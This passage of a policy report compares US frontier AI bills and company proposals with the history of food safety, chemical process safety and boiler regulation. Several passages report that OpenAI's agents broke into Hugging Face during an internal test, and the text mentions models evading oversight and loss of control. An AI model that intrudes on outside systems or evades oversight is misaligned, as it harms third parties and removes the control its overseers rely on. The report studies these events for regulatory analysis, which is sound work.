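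The bill differs most from the state laws in its rulemaking. Within 180 days, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and would review them every year. An official could then judge a threshold too vague or a safeguard too weak. This addresses the main weakness of SB 53, which leaves the quality of a framework to the company. The rulemaking could also let federal rules follow changes in company practice without a new statute.

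The verifiers' standard is more doubtful. A developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. For example, a model with $300 billion in expected benefits and a 5% chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe could pass, because the expected loss is only $100 billion. These figures are invented, and the bill gives no method for the calculation. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to keep risks below levels they considered intolerable, which is a different and probably stricter standard. Verifiers would also need probability estimates, which Anthropic found it couldn't supply for biological weapons even with full access to its own models.

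A verifier must report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The bill's text doesn't oblige the developer to carry out the recommendations, though the regulations may specify when it must. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

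Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Illinois, by contrast, made its evaluators liable to penalties. Immunity should attract more organisations to the work, but it would weaken one reason to be careful. The remaining deterrent is losing the licence, which the government would have to revoke if models the verifier approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the failure and the developer ignored its advice.

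The bill also undoes California's late amendments on incidents. Theft of weights and loss of control would count as incidents whether or not anyone was hurt, so the breach at Hugging Face would probably have been reportable, although the bill doesn't define loss of control. The breach can't have inspired this provision, because the text is dated 22 July, a day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

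The bill's emergency power has no counterpart in company practice. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other part of the federal government could restrict a model on these grounds.

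Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. He likes that it leaves technical standards out of the statute and has licensed experts apply them. He traces this approach to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. So the idea of using verifiers came partly from someone at a frontier company, but not from anything a company had tried.

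King also believes that verifiers would compete on quality, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. That is true, but developers may not want a strict one either, so the licence has to give verifiers an incentive to be strict.

He identifies two gaps. First, a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests to fall into the strictest tier, so one that spent more than $10 billion before earning much would escape it. (On the bill's figures, a company with less than $50 million in revenue would escape even the duty to publish a framework.) Second, the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but never lower it, although better training methods may soon produce equally dangerous models with less computation.

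### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published two days before the June draft, proposes "reverse federalism," in which states develop and refine common rules that Congress then adopts for the whole country. It names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the foundation of a federal law, and calls for Congress to go further before displacing state laws on the same risks. Companies would publish frameworks, pay for yearly audits and protect whistleblowers. Because those state laws had copied the companies' practices, a federal law based on them would require OpenAI to follow its own practices, along with a few duties it hadn't chosen.

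OpenAI's proposal adds a compulsory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead without penalty, so a poorly funded CAISI would check very little. The proposal also limited incident reports to "deployed models." The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, using an unreleased model. The proposal would not have covered this incident, the company's worst, unless internal use counts as deployment.

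Anthropic published its legislative proposals, the Advanced AI Framework, in June, and on 16 October Politico reported that the company was showing lawmakers a draft bill. A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill would put the June proposals into effect. It would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and model reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill uses language from California's laws. The June framework would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million *or* their yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion, which avoids King's gap.

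| | FRONTIER Act (July) | OpenAI's blueprint (June) | Anthropic's draft bill (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published and followed; must meet federal minimums | Published, with a justification of remaining risks | Published safety plan |
| Outside checks | Yearly compliance audit; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Yearly compliance audit; assessments by bodies CAISI certifies | Periodic review by evaluators who register but need no licence |
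| Rulemaking | Commerce sets and revises minimum requirements | CAISI writes standards for assessments | Almost none |
| Emergency power | Commerce orders a suspension; the company can contest it | None for CAISI | Commerce asks a federal judge for a suspension |
| State laws displaced | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Laws on the same frontier risks | Some laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

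### The quarrel over Anthropic's bill

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, had called the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan "net-negative as written" and the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," according to King. He thought Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He preferred its provisions on auditors' access to information, though he considered them incomplete, but judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency power. He said new bills should go further because the politics had shifted towards safety since July. He also objected to unlicensed auditors because they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

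Zvi Mowshowitz, whose blog thezvi collected these reactions, rejected the bill outright. He accused Anthropic of using the last weeks of a Republican Congress to displace the most important state laws in return for some transparency and little enforcement. He wasn't sure passing it would be better than doing nothing. He wrote this before reading the whole text and relied on people who had read it.

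One of them was Nathan Calvin, who found parts of the bill sensible but thought it would protect the public less than existing law does. In his reading, the bill would stop states from suspending a model to protect their citizens and leave that power to a federal government that could hardly use it. Officials would have to show that no alternative would prevent an imminent catastrophe, and the bill would require a court to consider the harm to the developer but not the harm to everyone else.

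Bullock offered the best defence, arguing that rulemaking and shutdown powers are the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. Anthropic has reason to fear that, since the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend models in June. It also has a commercial interest in being hard to shut down, and nobody outside the company can tell the two motives apart.

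The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill involve the courts at different points. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order takes effect when the company receives it, and the company must then contest it. Under Anthropic's bill, the model stays in use until the government has persuaded a judge, which could delay action by critical days if the model were about to cause a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act avoids that delay, but an official acting out of spite could make a company lose weeks of business. The Act's time limits and the Secretary's burden of proof reduce that potential loss, whereas Anthropic's bill, if Calvin reads it correctly, does little to reduce the delay.

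Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's assembly, held Anthropic to the position in its June framework that Congress shouldn't displace state laws unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic was proposing. He thought the bill fell below that standard, and in places below existing state law, for instance on internal use and reporting deadlines.

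### Preemption and the states' case

Preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law, has been the most contested part of every federal proposal. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that only Congress can preempt state laws.

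The administration also pressed individual states. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill used California's computing and revenue thresholds and would have required companies to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. It died in the state senate. Seven months later Trump signed an accord asking companies for internal controls and outside auditors, which went beyond the Utah bill's reported duties.

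Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the June draft. The signers expected companies to use a federal freeze in court against state measures it was not meant to cover. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments give Congress examples to build on (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). OpenAI uses the same phrase in its blueprint but wants the states' experiments on frontier safety to stop once Congress has acted. That makes sense if the states have already found the right rules, but none of their laws had been in force for a year, and New York's had yet to take effect.

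Industry's reply is that companies need one standard they can follow in all 50 states, as Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the panel. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), almost all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it has little bearing on rules for a few frontier developers, where the three existing state laws are already much alike.

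The FRONTIER Act narrowed the June draft's freeze so that it covered only new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, leaving states free to protect children and regulate how people use AI. This won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, according to Capitol Releases. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to stand until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise, there could be a long gap, because the duty to publish a framework would begin a year after enactment at the earliest, and very large developers would have another year after the government licensed the first available verifier.

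### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. They can set the agenda but lack the two-thirds of each house needed to override a presidential veto. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors in mid-November and will lapse and need to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

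On 19 November Trahan published a summary of her rewrite of the bill, which turns the preemption clause into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Politico reported that Obernolte had not signed on and that she might go ahead without him. Ted Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, also wants a floor and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House.

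A federal floor, which states could exceed, would settle the political dispute more easily than the legal one, because neither California's law nor the federal bill is stricter on every point. California's framework clause covers models that evade oversight inside the company, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act doesn't list, but California allows 15 days for most incident reports, while the federal bill allows 72 hours. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole, and it isn't clear who would do so because Trahan hasn't released the full text.

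Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill resembles Wasil's 2023 proposal more than any company framework.

Trahan's revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She published her summary nine days after Anthropic declared it had met its threshold for automated research, and four months after the Hugging Face breach became public. This is the best federal candidate so far for a rule that changed because of what happened when companies used their frameworks. The timing suggests a connection, but OpenAI had asked for assessments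 of the same danger in June, and the published accounts of the revision contain no explanation of what prompted it.

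## How food safety and chemical safety practices became law

Food and chemical companies wrote their own safety plans before American law required them to. A food plant's plan describes where bacteria or other hazards could get into the product and how staff will stop them. A chemical plant's plan does the same for fires, explosions and leaks of poisonous gas. Both resemble a frontier safety framework, because the company studies its own hazards and chooses most of the precautions. Both have been compulsory for about thirty years, long enough to see what the law added and where it failed.

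### A method designed for astronauts

Pillsbury, a company best known for flour, joined the American space food programme in 1959, according to Food Safety Magazine. It worked with NASA and the US Army's laboratories at Natick, Massachusetts. A sick astronaut would endanger the whole mission, but manufacturers at the time judged safety mainly by testing the finished product, which destroys the food tested. If one packet in 1,000 is contaminated, testing 60 packets gives only a 6% chance of finding a bad one, and a 95% chance requires testing about 3,000.

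The team borrowed failure modes and effects analysis, a technique that military engineers used on electrical parts. Engineers list the ways each part could fail and what would follow, then deal with those failures in advance. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* names Paul Lachance as the leader of the work in Houston and microbiologist Howard Bauman as the head of Pillsbury's part. The team looked for every point in production where a hazard could enter the food, wrote a procedure to control it, checked each point regularly and kept extensive records.

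NASA credits Bauman with persuading Pillsbury to adopt the method and then promoting it to others. Dowdy's *From Mercury to the ISS* adds that Pillsbury adopted it after a food safety problem of its own. Pillsbury presented the method at a national conference on food protection in 1971. It is now called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP.

The 1971 version had three parts, which Food Quality & Safety lists as finding the hazards, choosing the points at which to control them, and monitoring those points. Later versions made the limits, corrections, checks and records separate steps. For a company that cooks hamburgers, the method works roughly like this:

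1. **Find the hazard.** Beef can carry *E. coli* O157:H7, a bacterium that can cause kidney failure in children. Grinding spreads it from the surface of the meat to the middle, so browning the outside isn't enough.
2. **Pick the control point.** Cooking is the last step that can kill the bacteria.
3. **Set a limit.** The centre of each hamburger must reach 155°F (68°C) and stay there for about 15 seconds.
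4. **Monitor.** Staff put a thermometer into hamburgers from each batch and write down the reading.
5. **Correct.** If a reading is too low, staff cook the batch again or throw it away, and find out why the grill was too cool.

A manager also checks the thermometers and the records. Workers on the cooking line don't need to count bacteria, because microbiologists have already measured how quickly heat kills them.

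Canning is an example of how such a limit is set. The spores that cause botulism survive boiling, but at 121°C heat kills 90% of the remaining spores about every 0.21 minutes. Canners of foods such as meat and beans aim for at least twelve tenfold reductions, enough to cut a trillion spores to about one. This takes about 2.5 minutes (12 × 0.21) at the coldest part of the can. A factory inspector can check the time and temperature without knowing how the limit was calculated.

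### Rules that followed outbreaks

The first federal rule based on these ideas also covered canned food. In 1971 a man in New York State died of botulism after eating canned soup, and the canners' own trade association asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for regulation. The FDA issued its rule in 1973.

Rules for other foods took much longer. The FDA issued a HACCP rule for seafood in December 1995 and gave processors two years to comply. The seafood industry had supported compulsory controls, partly to reassure customers, and no single outbreak prompted the rule. One list of control points won't suit every product. Tuna and some other fish, for example, produce histamine if they get warm, and cooking doesn't destroy it, so the processor has to control the temperature from the moment the fish arrives.

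In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain caused an outbreak of *E. coli* O157:H7 in the northwestern United States. Consumer Federation of America's *The Promise and Problems of HACCP* (2015) reports that four children died and 623 people were sickened, while the National Law Review reports 732 sickened. Washington State already required restaurants to cook hamburgers to 155°F, but the chain had followed the federal recommendation of 140°F.

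Health officials then raised the recommended cooking temperature and started actively looking for cases of foodborne illness. In 1994 the Department of Agriculture (USDA) declared ground beef containing *E. coli* O157:H7 to be adulterated, which made it illegal to sell. In July 1996 the department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) issued *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems*, a rule that made HACCP compulsory for meat and poultry plants.

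According to FSIS's *Key Facts* (1996), the rule had four parts: a HACCP plan, written cleaning procedures, tests by the plant for ordinary *E. coli*, and tests by the government for *Salmonella*. Ordinary *E. coli* is mostly harmless, but its presence shows that faeces have touched the meat, which is the main way dangerous bacteria get there. The government's tests would show whether the plan was working. SB 53 has no equivalent to these government tests, since California doesn't test models.

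FSIS based its *Salmonella* limits on how common the bacterium already was nationwide, setting the limit for ground beef at 7.5% of samples. The EU's Code of Practice also measures companies against industry practice, but FSIS tested the meat rather than companies' descriptions of their methods. A limit set at the national average makes the worst plants improve but requires nothing of those already below it, so regulators have to lower it periodically if they want further improvement.

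### The plant that failed three times

In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided how far FSIS could enforce that limit. Under the 1996 rule, a plant that failed three series of *Salmonella* tests in a row would lose its inspectors. It would then have to close, because no company may sell meat without the USDA's "inspected and passed" mark.

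Supreme Beef, a meat-grinding company in Texas, had a HACCP plan. FSIS found *Salmonella* in 47% of samples in its first series of tests, which began in November 1998, and in 20.8% in the second. The company appealed, saying that its own tests of parallel samples had found only 7.5%, exactly the limit, but FSIS rejected the appeal. When the company was about to fail the third series, it promised to meet the standard within 180 days but did not explain how. It sued on the day FSIS was due to withdraw its inspectors.

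The law treats meat as adulterated if a company prepares it in insanitary conditions that may have "rendered" it injurious to health. The judges read "rendered" to mean that something must happen to the meat inside the plant, and they struck down the standard. Supreme Beef argued that the beef trimmings it bought already contained more *Salmonella* than other cuts, and the USDA did not dispute this. FSIS tested the meat leaving the plant but not the meat arriving, so its results could not show which company was at fault. The court also accepted that normal cooking kills *Salmonella*, so the bacterium alone did not make raw meat injurious under the statute.

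The same judges saw no conflict with an earlier decision in which another appeals court upheld an FDA rule requiring companies to heat and salt smoked fish to prevent botulism. In that case the bacteria also arrived with the raw fish, but the FDA had regulated how companies processed the fish in their own plants, not how many spores could be in the fish they bought. An agency that wants to enforce a result as well as a procedure therefore needs a statute that clearly lets it do so.

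The point about raw materials applies to AI companies too. A company can build a product on another developer's model, and testing the finished product won't show who introduced a dangerous ability or failed to remove it.

*Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (CIDRAP News, 2001) reported that the USDA had lost the power to close plants for exceeding the Salmonella limit. The department kept testing and, according to Food Engineering, said it would treat two failed series of tests as a reason to review a plant's whole food safety system.

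### Whether meat became safer

Contamination fell after the rule, but not steadily. Before the rule, USDA surveys found *Salmonella* on about 20% of broiler chickens. The figure was about 10% in the first years of compulsory HACCP, which plants adopted between 1998 and 2000, but it rose to about 16% by 2005. The USDA then announced that it would publish the names of poultry plants with poor results. It started doing so in 2008, and in 2009 it found *Salmonella* on about 7% of broilers.

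This pattern suggests that plants improve when they risk closure or embarrassment for failing. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the USDA had also changed how often it tested different plants, and there was no comparison group outside the rule.

The results for *E. coli* O157:H7 in ground beef are more instructive. The share of USDA samples that tested positive fell from about 0.9% in 2000 to about 0.2% in 2004, mostly after 2002. In October 2002, after a huge recall, the USDA told beef plants to reassess their plans. Many plants had decided that the bacterium was not reasonably likely to occur in their products, so their plans included no control for it. They had met the duty to write a plan, but that duty did much more good after the regulator questioned which hazards they had left out. Neither California nor New York has an agency that can order an AI company to make a similar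 reassessment.

Recorded *E. coli* O157 infections per person roughly halved between the late 1990s and 2010, while the *Salmonella* rate hardly changed. People catch *Salmonella* from many foods besides meat, so this doesn't prove that the meat rule failed, but it shows that contamination at inspected plants can fall sharply without a visible fall in illness. The USDA proposed enforceable *Salmonella* limits for raw poultry in 2024 and withdrew them in April 2025.

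### From Flixborough to Pasadena

Chemical companies developed their methods after a series of disasters. In 1974 an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Workers had replaced a damaged reactor with a temporary bypass pipe that nobody had properly designed, and the pipe burst. Two years later, a plant near Seveso in Italy released a cloud containing dioxin. European governments responded in 1982 with the Seveso Directive, a law on sites with major accident hazards.

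American regulators acted later. In December 1984, a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people, according to *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), published by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA checked American plants that made or used the same gas and found that its rules covered workers' daily exposure to chemicals but not sudden large releases. In August 1985, a leak at Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people. After special inspections of a small part of the industry, OSHA concluded that inspectors had to look at how a company managed its plant as well as at the equipment.

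Industry was writing guidance in the same years. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985 in response to Bhopal, and the centre published manuals on finding and managing hazards. The Chemical Manufacturers Association issued a report on the subject. The American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 750, *Management of Process Hazards*, in 1990. Organization Resources Counselors, a consulting group for large companies, drafted recommendations and gave them to OSHA.

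An explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 24 people in October 1989, by OSHA's count. Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules* attributes OSHA's tighter rules to that accident, although OSHA traced the work back to Bhopal. OSHA published its proposal on 17 July 1990, twelve days after an explosion at an Arco plant near Houston killed 17. In November Congress ordered OSHA to finish a standard within a year and listed fourteen elements it had to contain. OSHA issued the final version in February 1992.

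### What OSHA took from the industry and what it changed

The standard, called Process Safety Management, requires a company to collect information about its chemicals and equipment, analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures, train workers, maintain critical equipment, investigate incidents and audit itself. The company may use any of several established methods for the analysis, including the failure modes and effects analysis that the space food team had adapted.

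Under the rule on plant changes, for example, a company must consider in writing how altering equipment would affect safety before it makes the change, unless it is only replacing a part with an equivalent one. It must then tell the affected workers and check the equipment before starting it again. At Flixborough, such a review would have required someone to ask whether the temporary pipe could take the pressure.

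Many plants already did much of this. Oil & Gas Journal reported that the standard would mainly give accepted engineering practice the force of federal law, with fines for companies that ignored it. The industry largely agreed. The American Petroleum Institute supported the rule, and a witness from the oil company Oryx testified that OSHA's proposal and the institute's Recommended Practice 750 were similar and would both make workplaces safer. An appendix to the standard refers employers to Recommended Practice 750 and to guidelines from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, according to J. J. Keller.

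But the petroleum institute published its written guidance in the same year as OSHA's proposal, so OSHA could not have learned much from watching companies follow it. OSHA relied instead on the older engineering practices behind the guidance, its own inspections and the experience of companies that had run similar programmes.

OSHA also simplified the industry's test for which plants to cover. The petroleum institute's practice applied where more than five tons of flammable gas or vapour could escape within minutes in a "credible" accident. OSHA worried that companies and inspectors would argue over what was credible, and that a plant might be covered one day and not the next as conditions changed. Its rule instead covers processes with at least 10,000 pounds (five short tons) of flammable liquid or gas, with some exceptions. The institute preferred its own test because only a small part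 of a crude oil spill quickly turns to vapour. It said it could accept the 10,000-pound figure if OSHA counted only the part that would vaporise, but OSHA refused this as well.

Legislators who use compute thresholds for AI have made the same trade, accepting a cruder test because it is easier to check.

OSHA predicted that within five years the standard would cut injuries and illnesses from potentially catastrophic incidents by at least 80%. Its evidence included one company's own figures, which suggested a 97.5% reduction, and a consultant's experience with 500 firms. The White House budget office doubted the prediction, pointing to a power plant project that had cut accidents by only 56%. OSHA answered that a fuller programme with legal force, applied to more dangerous plants, could reasonably make up the difference.

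The budget office also suggested that the rule expire after five years if it didn't significantly reduce accidents. OSHA refused, partly because the rule would take five years to come fully into effect. It said it could amend the rule in the usual way if experience showed a need.

### A list from 1992

The standard covers a plant if it has enough flammable material, makes explosives or uses more than a set quantity of any chemical on a list of 137 entries. OSHA compiled the list from others by New Jersey, Delaware, the World Bank, the European Community, the petroleum institute and others, and calculated many of the quantities itself. For highly reactive chemicals, for instance, it used the amount that could produce a blast pressure of 2.3 pounds per square inch at 100 metres.

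These quantities are measurable and have a physical basis, but deciding which chemicals belong on the list is difficult. During the rulemaking, companies and trade groups warned OSHA that it would struggle to add chemicals later without a published technical basis for choosing them. Organization Resources Counselors offered a formula. OSHA's proposal had included an index that would have automatically brought newly developed chemicals under the standard, but the final version left it out. OSHA said it could consider how to add chemicals when the need arose.

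In April 1995, an explosion at the Napp Technologies plant in Lodi, New Jersey, killed five workers. OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigated together and recommended that both agencies consider listing more reactive chemicals, but neither did.

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, then studied accidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions as a group. CSB's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) identified 167 serious accidents of this kind between January 1980 and June 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor EPA's process safety rules covered.

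OSHA had chosen its reactive chemicals from a 1975 National Fire Protection Association document that rates the instability of substances from 0 to 4. OSHA included those rated 3 or 4, which make up 38 of the 137 entries on its list. The association had designed the ratings to help emergency crews. They cover only 325 substances and mostly don't account for reactions between chemicals. Only 10% of the accidents in the Board's study involved a chemical rated 3 or 4, while about 60% involved chemicals with no rating or a rating of 0.

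The Board explained that reactivity often depends on temperature, pressure, quantity, impurities and whatever else is in the tank, rather than on a single chemical alone. Incompatible chemicals caused 36% of the accidents, and runaway reactions caused 35%. Adding chemicals to the list would therefore help only a little, so the Board recommended covering combinations and conditions as well. The published literature already described the hazards in more than 90% of the accidents.

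A law that applies to AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation has a similar weakness. A model's danger may depend on the tools it can use, the other models it works with and the access its users give it, and the amount of training computation doesn't measure any of these.

OSHA preferred outreach to a new rule. The Board welcomed the outreach but replied that a revision was still needed, based on the evidence, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US CSB continues to call for stronger rules on reactive chemicals*.

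### West, Texas, and after

On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them firefighters and other emergency responders, and injured more than 260. Ammonium nitrate was not on OSHA's process safety list or EPA's equivalent. Older OSHA rules covered its storage, but process safety rules did not require the depot to analyse how it might explode. Federal investigators concluded in 2016 that someone had started the fire deliberately. Better safety management might not have prevented the fire, but it could have kept the fertiliser away from wood and warned the firefighters that it might explode.

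President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety, and in December 2013 OSHA asked for comments on changing the standard, including for reactive hazards, but the standard did not change. Reed Smith's *OSHA PSM Rule Revisions Revived* describes a revision that had been "on the horizon" for almost a decade, as federal attention shifted with each administration. OSHA told the Board that it had been collecting better accident data since 2014, and the Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* shows that OSHA was still evaluating how to deal with reactive hazards in October 2021. In September 2025, OSHA placed the revision among its long-term actions. The list is now 34 years old, and according to the law firm Orr & Reno, the 2026 agenda still classes the revision as long-term, meaning OSHA expects no new step within twelve months.

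It is unclear how much the standard reduced accidents, and OSHA's predicted 80% reduction has not been confirmed. In 2002 the Board found that federal data could not show the number, severity or causes of reactive accidents, or whether they were becoming rarer. EPA's records for the plants it covers show about 150 accidents a year from 2004 to 2013 and roughly 100 a year from 2016 to 2020. This decline is encouraging, but the records start long after 1992, and plants have closed, changed their processes or stopped storing some chemicals, which could also explain the drop.

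A lack of data can also make a safety rule harder to defend. EPA's 1996 rule took many of its requirements from OSHA's standard, as Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* explains. In 2024 EPA added further requirements, including third-party audits, and in February 2026 it proposed to remove or reduce many of them. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) justifies this partly by the absence of specific data showing that the provisions had prevented or would prevent accidents. The audit requirements were only two years old and could hardly have produced such data. A regulator that wants to keep a safety rule should begin counting accidents and near misses before the rule takes effect, so that it can compare the numbers before and after.

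### How boiler rules kept changing

American boiler rules had a similar beginning but have stayed up to date. Around 1900, American steam boilers exploded hundreds of times a year. In March 1905, an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Another explosion followed in nearby Lynn, and the state passed a boiler law in 1907. Other states began writing their own rules, which made it harder for manufacturers to sell across state lines. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a common code, and states and cities gradually made it law. Many of the inspectors who checked the boilers worked for insurance companies, which would have to pay for an explosion.

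The code sets a measurable limit called a design factor. Under the first edition, a boiler had to be about five times as strong as its working pressure required, so one that would burst at 1,000 pounds per square inch could run at no more than 200. As steel, welding and inspection improved, engineers on the committees that revise the code every couple of years lowered the factor to 4 and later, for many pressure vessels, to 3.5. States can adopt a new edition without rewriting the whole law.

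OSHA, by contrast, based part of its list on a 1975 document and never moved to a later one. A drawback of the boiler approach is that manufacturers and users sit on the committees and can resist expensive changes. But the committees also include insurers and public inspectors, who lose money or reputation if the code is too weak.

### What made the move to law work

Years of use helped most when they had established a specific number. Well before 1973, canners and microbiologists had worked out how long to heat a can, and meat companies had known of HACCP for 25 years before the USDA required it. But years of use were not essential, since Massachusetts regulated boilers by law before any national code existed.

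A measurable limit mattered more. Staff can take a hamburger's temperature and an inspector can read a pressure gauge, and the limits on both come from measurements of how bacteria die or metal fails. Process safety rules have a measurable threshold for which plants they cover, but mostly lack one for how well those plants must manage a hazard. How well a plant manages a hazard depends on the quality of the company's own analysis, which is much harder to enforce.

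Inspectors made the limits effective. Federal inspectors are present whenever a slaughterhouse operates, and its meat can't be sold without their approval. OSHA visits chemical plants only occasionally, and companies are responsible for the audits that the standard requires every three years. Even in meat plants, inspectors could use their most powerful sanction only where the statute allowed it, as Supreme Beef showed.

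Visible accidents gave regulators the political support to act, but they also tended to produce rules that targeted the most recent disaster. Bhopal involved a single toxic chemical, so a list of dangerous chemicals was a natural response, but the Napp explosion and many other accidents came from mixtures. Waiting for an accident before making AI frameworks binding would also mean accepting the harm that accident causes.

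Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Companies have used safety frameworks for only three years and have rewritten them often, though filters against biological misuse have a reasonable record. Accidents have been visible since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but they have been mild compared with Bhopal or Jack in the Box, and nobody keeps a complete public count of them. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having inspectors, and California and New York have none. The most serious gap is the lack of a measurable limit. Regulators cannot tell how likely a catastrophe is from training computation or a score on a biology test, and no one has yet made measurements for AI like those microbiologists made for the botulism spore.

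## Whether early templates lock in weak rules

OSHA still uses its 1992 list of dangerous chemicals, although investigators showed long ago what the list misses. Economists call this lock-in, meaning that an early design persists because it has become hard to change, even when people know of a better one. California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws with nearly the same definitions, some of which already look dated, and Congress has drafts that borrow from them.

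### Why early choices persist

The economic historian Paul David made the idea famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typewriter makers settled on the QWERTY keyboard in the nineteenth century. Typists learned it, so offices bought QWERTY machines, and the next typists learned it too. David argued that the layout survived even though the rival Dvorak keyboard was faster. He cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of work.

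Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They thought the Navy study was badly designed and pointed to a 1956 government test in which Dvorak had no advantage. A design can also last because it is good enough, so anyone who claims lock-in has to show that a better one was available.

Brian Arthur supplied the mathematics in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. If the effect is strong enough, a few early choices made for accidental reasons can decide which technology wins, and the winner may be the worse one. The political scientist Paul Pierson applied this to government in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), using four sources of the effect that Arthur had identified. All four are present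 in frontier AI law:

- Set-up costs. California's Office of Emergency Services has to build channels for reports, and companies have to write documents that satisfy the law. Nobody wants to pay for this twice. Scott Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, expect the state's first decisions, such as how detailed a framework must be, to shape its practice for years.
- Learning. People get better at using rules they know. Law firms already explain each new state law to clients by listing how it differs from California's.
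- Coordination. A developer releases the same model in every state, so shared definitions save it work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national compliance standard.
- Expectations. A legislature may prefer a text that it expects others to adopt. Newsom encouraged this when he signed SB 53, which he presented as a way to shape policy beyond California's borders, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

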